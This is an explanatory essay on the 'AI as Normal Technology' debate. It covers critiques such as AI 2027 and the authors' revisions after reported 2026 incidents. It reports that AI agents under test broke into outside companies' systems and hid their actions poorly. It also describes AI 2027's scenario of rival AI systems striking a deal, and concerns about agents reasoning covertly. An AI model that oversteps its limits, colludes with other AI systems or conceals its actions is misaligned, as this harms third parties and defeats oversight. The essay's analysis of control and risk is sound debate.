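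This decision is a small piece of evidence for the distraction argument. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the superintelligence worldview dominated the debate, and they wanted to offer an alternative. That left two of the best-known critics of present-day products with less time for those products. But they made the choice themselves, and they still test agents built on models that companies already sell.

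### Why they expect slow change

The essay divides AI progress into stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, gives an example of each:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Some people start using the products | Individuals create simple apps with AI |
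| Adaptation | People and organisations change how they do things | Extreme personalisation |

Adaptation can take decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

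Progress is also slower when mistakes can do harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because a bad version can kill someone.

Chatbots seem to have spread much faster. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI. But according to the essay, this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

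Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that AI will transform the economy over decades, no matter how fast laboratories invent new methods. They later reduced the thesis to a causal chain in which AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and governments, companies and users can influence the result at every step. They considered this "a very weak claim" and noted that many readers found it almost tautological.

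The thesis is hard to reject in that form, since a model has to reach workers before it can change how they work. But the essay's policy advice depends on the stronger claims that the steps are slow and that serious harm cannot happen before the later ones.

### Capability without power

The essay distinguishes capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change the world around it). People who fear superintelligence expect growing capability to bring growing power, and then a loss of human control. Because they doubt that anyone could keep an extremely capable system from gaining power, they concentrate on alignment, which here means ensuring that such a system does not act against human interests.

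Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent this from giving AI systems dangerous amounts of power. A bank, for example, could let a very capable system read its accounts to look for fraud without letting it move any money. Companies can also audit systems before using them, monitor them in use, and make sure people can reverse what the systems do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of this sort of supervision.

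Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies would do this mostly out of self-interest, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might steal them, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They also cite self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

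The critics acknowledge that market pressure does not always make products safe. After a car crash, it is usually fairly clear which product was at fault. But researchers still disagree about what harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, so companies have had less reason to make them safe.

### Resilience or restriction

Since some controls will fail, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to keep functioning after a shock. They propose early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and stronger defences against specific threats. Most of these would be useful even if no one ever builds a superintelligence.

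Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open models. They had already argued in 2023 that falling costs and widespread knowledge would defeat such limits. "AI as Normal Technology" adds that if only a few companies may build powerful models, a flaw in one model could affect thousands of services at once, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

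Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the essay that the two approaches conflict. Open models and wider access to AI would help defenders and stop a few companies from gaining too much power, but they could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open models and wider access cautiously and be ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the critics' argument about jobs but not their argument about risk. They replied in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which explains that the two arguments rest on different premises. The argument about jobs relies on slow adoption, which gives workers time to adjust. But a criminal can misuse a model before any organisation adopts it, so the danger from misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

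In the same reply, they argue that restrictions would work for only a few months, because openly available models were only a few months behind the best ones. Enforcing them for longer would require more and more government control over what people may build and publish. They again cite their book's example of automated tools for finding software flaws, which helped defenders without being banned. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

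Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires money and cooperation between many agencies. This weakens the case for relying on resilience. Even a few months' delay could help if hospitals used the time to fix their systems, but if they don't, neither delay nor a policy of resilience will protect them.

### AI 2027 and the argument about speed

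The best-known opposing view, AI 2027, also appeared in April 2025. It is a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which AI companies use their own models to speed up AI research until the models far surpass people. In the worst ending, the United States and China each rely on an AI system for protection from the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. In another ending, humanity survives partly because a mediocre control system gives it some time. Prospect magazine presented Narayanan and Kapoor's paper as an important but much less hyped alternative to predictions like Kokotajlo's.

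Alexander and his colleagues answered the paper later that year in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and thought the resulting systems would make arguments about AI's limits irrelevant.

They also argued that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that use of AI among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that professionals can bypass the cautious institutions that were supposed to slow adoption. They don't refute the claim that people are slow to delegate important work, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

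AI 2027 describes a scenario that depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and hardly at all on most of the economy. AI companies are lightly regulated, unusually good at using AI, and eager to use it in their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. Their evidence about hospitals and factories therefore has little bearing on AI companies or armed forces.

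The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed can't be a fundamental limit. Future systems might need less practice. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent 16 years moving around in the physical world, but it suggests that the limit comes partly from today's methods.

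*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, concedes that adoption may be slow but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues mainly that the comparison with electricity fails because earlier technologies gave people better tools to think and work with, while AI can do the thinking itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected every reference class for AI-caused extinction in 2024, yet they used electricity, computers and the internet as a reference class for AI's effects on society. They could reply that they have several examples and can explain why adoption took so long in each case. That makes the comparison reasonable for offices and factories, but much less so for a system that might act without being adopted.

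### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will far outperform people at most important mental tasks, as it has at chess. They made two testable predictions: AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project saw no reason why human ability should be the limit. Forecasters have kept improving, first when researchers identified superforecasters and then when they learned to combine forecasts, so it would have been wrong to call the best performance of 1980 unbeatable. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar argument using chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued that a person and a computer together would still beat a computer alone. By about 2013, according to the post, the human partner had become useless.

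The post's claim that both predictions are already failing goes too far. On forecasting, it cites research in which language models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, and were on course to catch up in mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about whether AI would pull ahead of trained people, and this research projects only that it will draw level with them.

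On persuasion, the post cites an experiment in which a personalised GPT-4 usually beat people in debates. But participants risked nothing by changing their opinions, and neither did those in the policy conversations in which AI later beat champion debaters. The post also mentions several people who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. These deaths are a grave reason for concern about chatbots, but individual cases can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person. The prediction therefore remains largely untested, because an experimenter cannot ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

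### How much common ground there is

The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents. Both teams support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and it expects the companies' models to become dangerous first.

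It strongly disputes the essay's claim that research on AI safety concentrates too heavily on dangerous capabilities. At major AI conferences, it says, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also compares Microsoft's 400 or more staff working on responsible AI with its estimate of about 125 researchers studying extreme risks at all companies combined. The second figure is an extrapolation from a 2022 estimate, so it is very rough. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, extinction is unlikely to dominate research on AI's harms.

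### Objections to the word "normal"

Some readers find "normal" too mild for what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives leaving many of their biggest decisions to AI. The post's author thinks such systems would be close to human-level intelligence, and can't see how that would be normal. A favourable reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell expects the phrase to cause "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but would not have conveyed their disagreement with the superintelligence worldview.

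Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, makes nearly the opposite objection in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Watters thinks calling AI "normal" concedes too much, and asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". In Watters's view, AI still doesn't work as advertised, so perhaps people have got used to the deception. Watters also thinks "normal" implies that progress is inevitable, and cites the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. Watters rejects warnings of extinction too, on the grounds that they exaggerate what AI can do and leave out society's ability to respond.

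Watters admits this reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they don't consider AI mundane. The claim that AI doesn't work as advertised is also too sweeping after the mathematical proofs of 2026. But Watters has a point about the essay's assumptions. The essay treats slow adoption mainly as an obstacle to AI's benefits and advises governments on how to remove it, so it offers little help to a school that wants to keep AI out of its classrooms.

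### What the authors revised after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents that leading companies were testing broke into outside companies' systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, reviewed that September which of their views had held up:

| Subject | View in 2025 | View in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company precautions | Market forces would often be enough to make companies control their AI | They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions |
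| Where risks arise | Mainly in deployment | They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing |
| Cybersecurity | AI would often help defenders more than attackers | They had underestimated how fast capabilities could improve, and attackers might gain the advantage |
| Warning signs | Change would be gradual enough for people to respond | The incidents supported this |

The concession about development matters most for the thesis. These agents did harm while their makers were still testing them, so the slow process of building products and winning customers gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor had already recognised that criminals need not wait for adoption, but in these incidents harm came before adoption with no criminal involved.

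They also weaken the argument about the literal-minded robot. An unsafe system may well fail its early tests, as that argument predicts, but a test protects the public only if the developer can contain the effects of the test.

Others had raised concerns about companies' precautions before the incidents. In 2025 the AI Futures Project cited the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that its makers had apparently not tested. In May 2026, *AI is not normal technology* argued that companies in a race have a reason to tolerate errors if that lets them move faster. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported the same concern among researchers after the break-ins.

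Narayanan and Kapoor could have foreseen the problem from their own theory. The 2025 essay described how meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies neglected safety when accidents mostly harmed other people. Similarly, when an AI company's agent breaks into another firm's computers, much of the damage falls on someone other than the AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which would shift the cost back to the companies.

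Kapoor and Narayanan say they underestimated the cybersecurity risk because of "jaggedness", the tendency of models to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Someone who judges the danger by a model's average ability, or by how slowly businesses adopt it, will overlook the tasks at which it excels. They now think AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and call for urgent action.

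### What the incidents do not settle

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was fairly small. Kapoor and Narayanan credit AI safety campaigners with keeping up pressure on the companies.

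This evidence is reassuring, but it has two problems. First, investigators can only describe agents that somebody noticed, so the known cases will include few that hid their tracks well. Second, the AI Futures Project also expects continuous change. It compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. Both sides would therefore predict small incidents before large ones.

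They disagree about whether people can respond quickly enough. If a legislature took 18 months to write and pass a law, and METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizons would double five times, and models would be completing tasks 32 times as long when the law took effect. A law based on the first incident could be out of date by then, although a general duty to contain agents would stay useful longer than a list of known faults.

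Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI safety researchers largely saw the incidents as a failure of alignment, while security specialists largely saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. The safety researchers, in their account, expect such failures to become more frequent and damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that the incidents were primarily a security failure, and think developers would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they don't think control of increasingly capable agents is a solved problem.

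Both diagnoses could be right. If a dog gets out through an open gate, the owner should have closed it. But if the dog tries the gate every night, the owner needs a stronger gate and would also benefit from training the dog better. The AI Futures Project had made a similar argument a year earlier about intelligence agencies, which secure their computers but also check whether their staff are working for another country.

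Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each one, starting with cyberattacks, because agents can carry those out on their own. This gives officials something definite to fix, but it depends on someone recognising each danger in time. Kapoor and Narayanan say the urgency of cyberattacks became clear only over the preceding few months. The next danger might not become clear until something has gone wrong.

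### The line between speculative and documented harm

When Kapoor and Narayanan criticised the pause letter in March 2023, they called loss of control a speculative risk and security flaws in existing models a real one. The 2026 incidents fit neither category very well. Companies lost control of some of their own agents, partly because their security was poor, but humanity did not lose control of AI, and no outside attacker was exploiting a flaw in the models.

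Loss of control is now a documented harm, if it means that AI systems act outside the limits their operators set and the operators do not promptly stop them. Kapoor and Narayanan were right in 2023 that security deserved more attention, but they expected new dangers to come mainly from the thousands of apps built on existing models. The documented cases instead involved some of the most capable models, during their developers' own tests.

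Extinction through loss of control remains speculative, in the ordinary sense that nothing like it has happened. The 2025 essay used a stricter definition, under which a risk is speculative if we don't know whether its true probability is zero and more research could tell us. Its example was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on choices nobody has made yet.

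The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put its probability before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could change those estimates just as research could change estimates about AI. Some of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously, such as a loss of social trust, are uncertain in the same way. *AI is not normal technology* adds that the outcome for AI depends on billions of future choices about how to use it, which makes it more like nuclear war than an asteroid strike.

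These objections are convincing about the definition, but they don't show that the risk of extinction is high. The AI Futures Project also compares the essay's attitude with that of people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison is a fair warning against waiting for certainty, but it exaggerates how much the two sides differ, since Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare for catastrophes. They oppose preparations that restrict people's freedom on the basis of a risk that nobody can estimate.

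Placing scenarios on a scale may be more useful than drawing a line between them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses two axes, one for how many people a scenario affects and how severely, and the other for how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The incidents of 2026 belong near the bottom of both axes, while human extinction would be at the top.

Small incidents are evidence about the risk of catastrophe, but how much they should change someone's estimate depends on what that person believed before. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things: an AI system acts outside its limits, its developer fails to contain it, nobody can stop it afterwards, and it is able to do enormous harm. Someone who gave each a one-in-ten chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would have put the total risk at one in 10,000. The incidents established the first two, so this person's estimate should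 rise to one in 100. Someone who already thought the first two were almost certain has learned very little. These figures are invented, and the incidents don't show how likely the last two are.

### Self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, which their 2024 book had treated as nothing new. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. For example, people would still need permission to use a better model to drive a car or test a drug.

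Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul that July. He said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as the example. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier statement, since self-improvement could be gradual. But with this condition, the framework can't be used to rule out a sudden change, because it applies only if there isn't one.

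Narayanan said that people should take AI self-improvement seriously, although he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it". His main reason was that no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected AI to change jobs radically but to amplify what people can do rather than replace them, and he urged his audience to build skills that complement it.

The reasoning about jobs is sound. If a company announced a much better legal model tomorrow, law firms would still have to test it, insure against its mistakes and decide who signs the documents. But AI 2027 is mainly about what happens inside AI companies, where a model can start speeding up research without any law firm buying it. Narayanan gave the talk two months before he and Kapoor acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, the stage at which any self-improvement would begin.

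According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said in an interview that he would significantly revise his view of the pace of progress if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents can do far more than those of early 2025, but in tests of airline customer service they still made wrong charges and refunds. Whether they meet his condition depends on how many such mistakes an assistant can make and still count as working.
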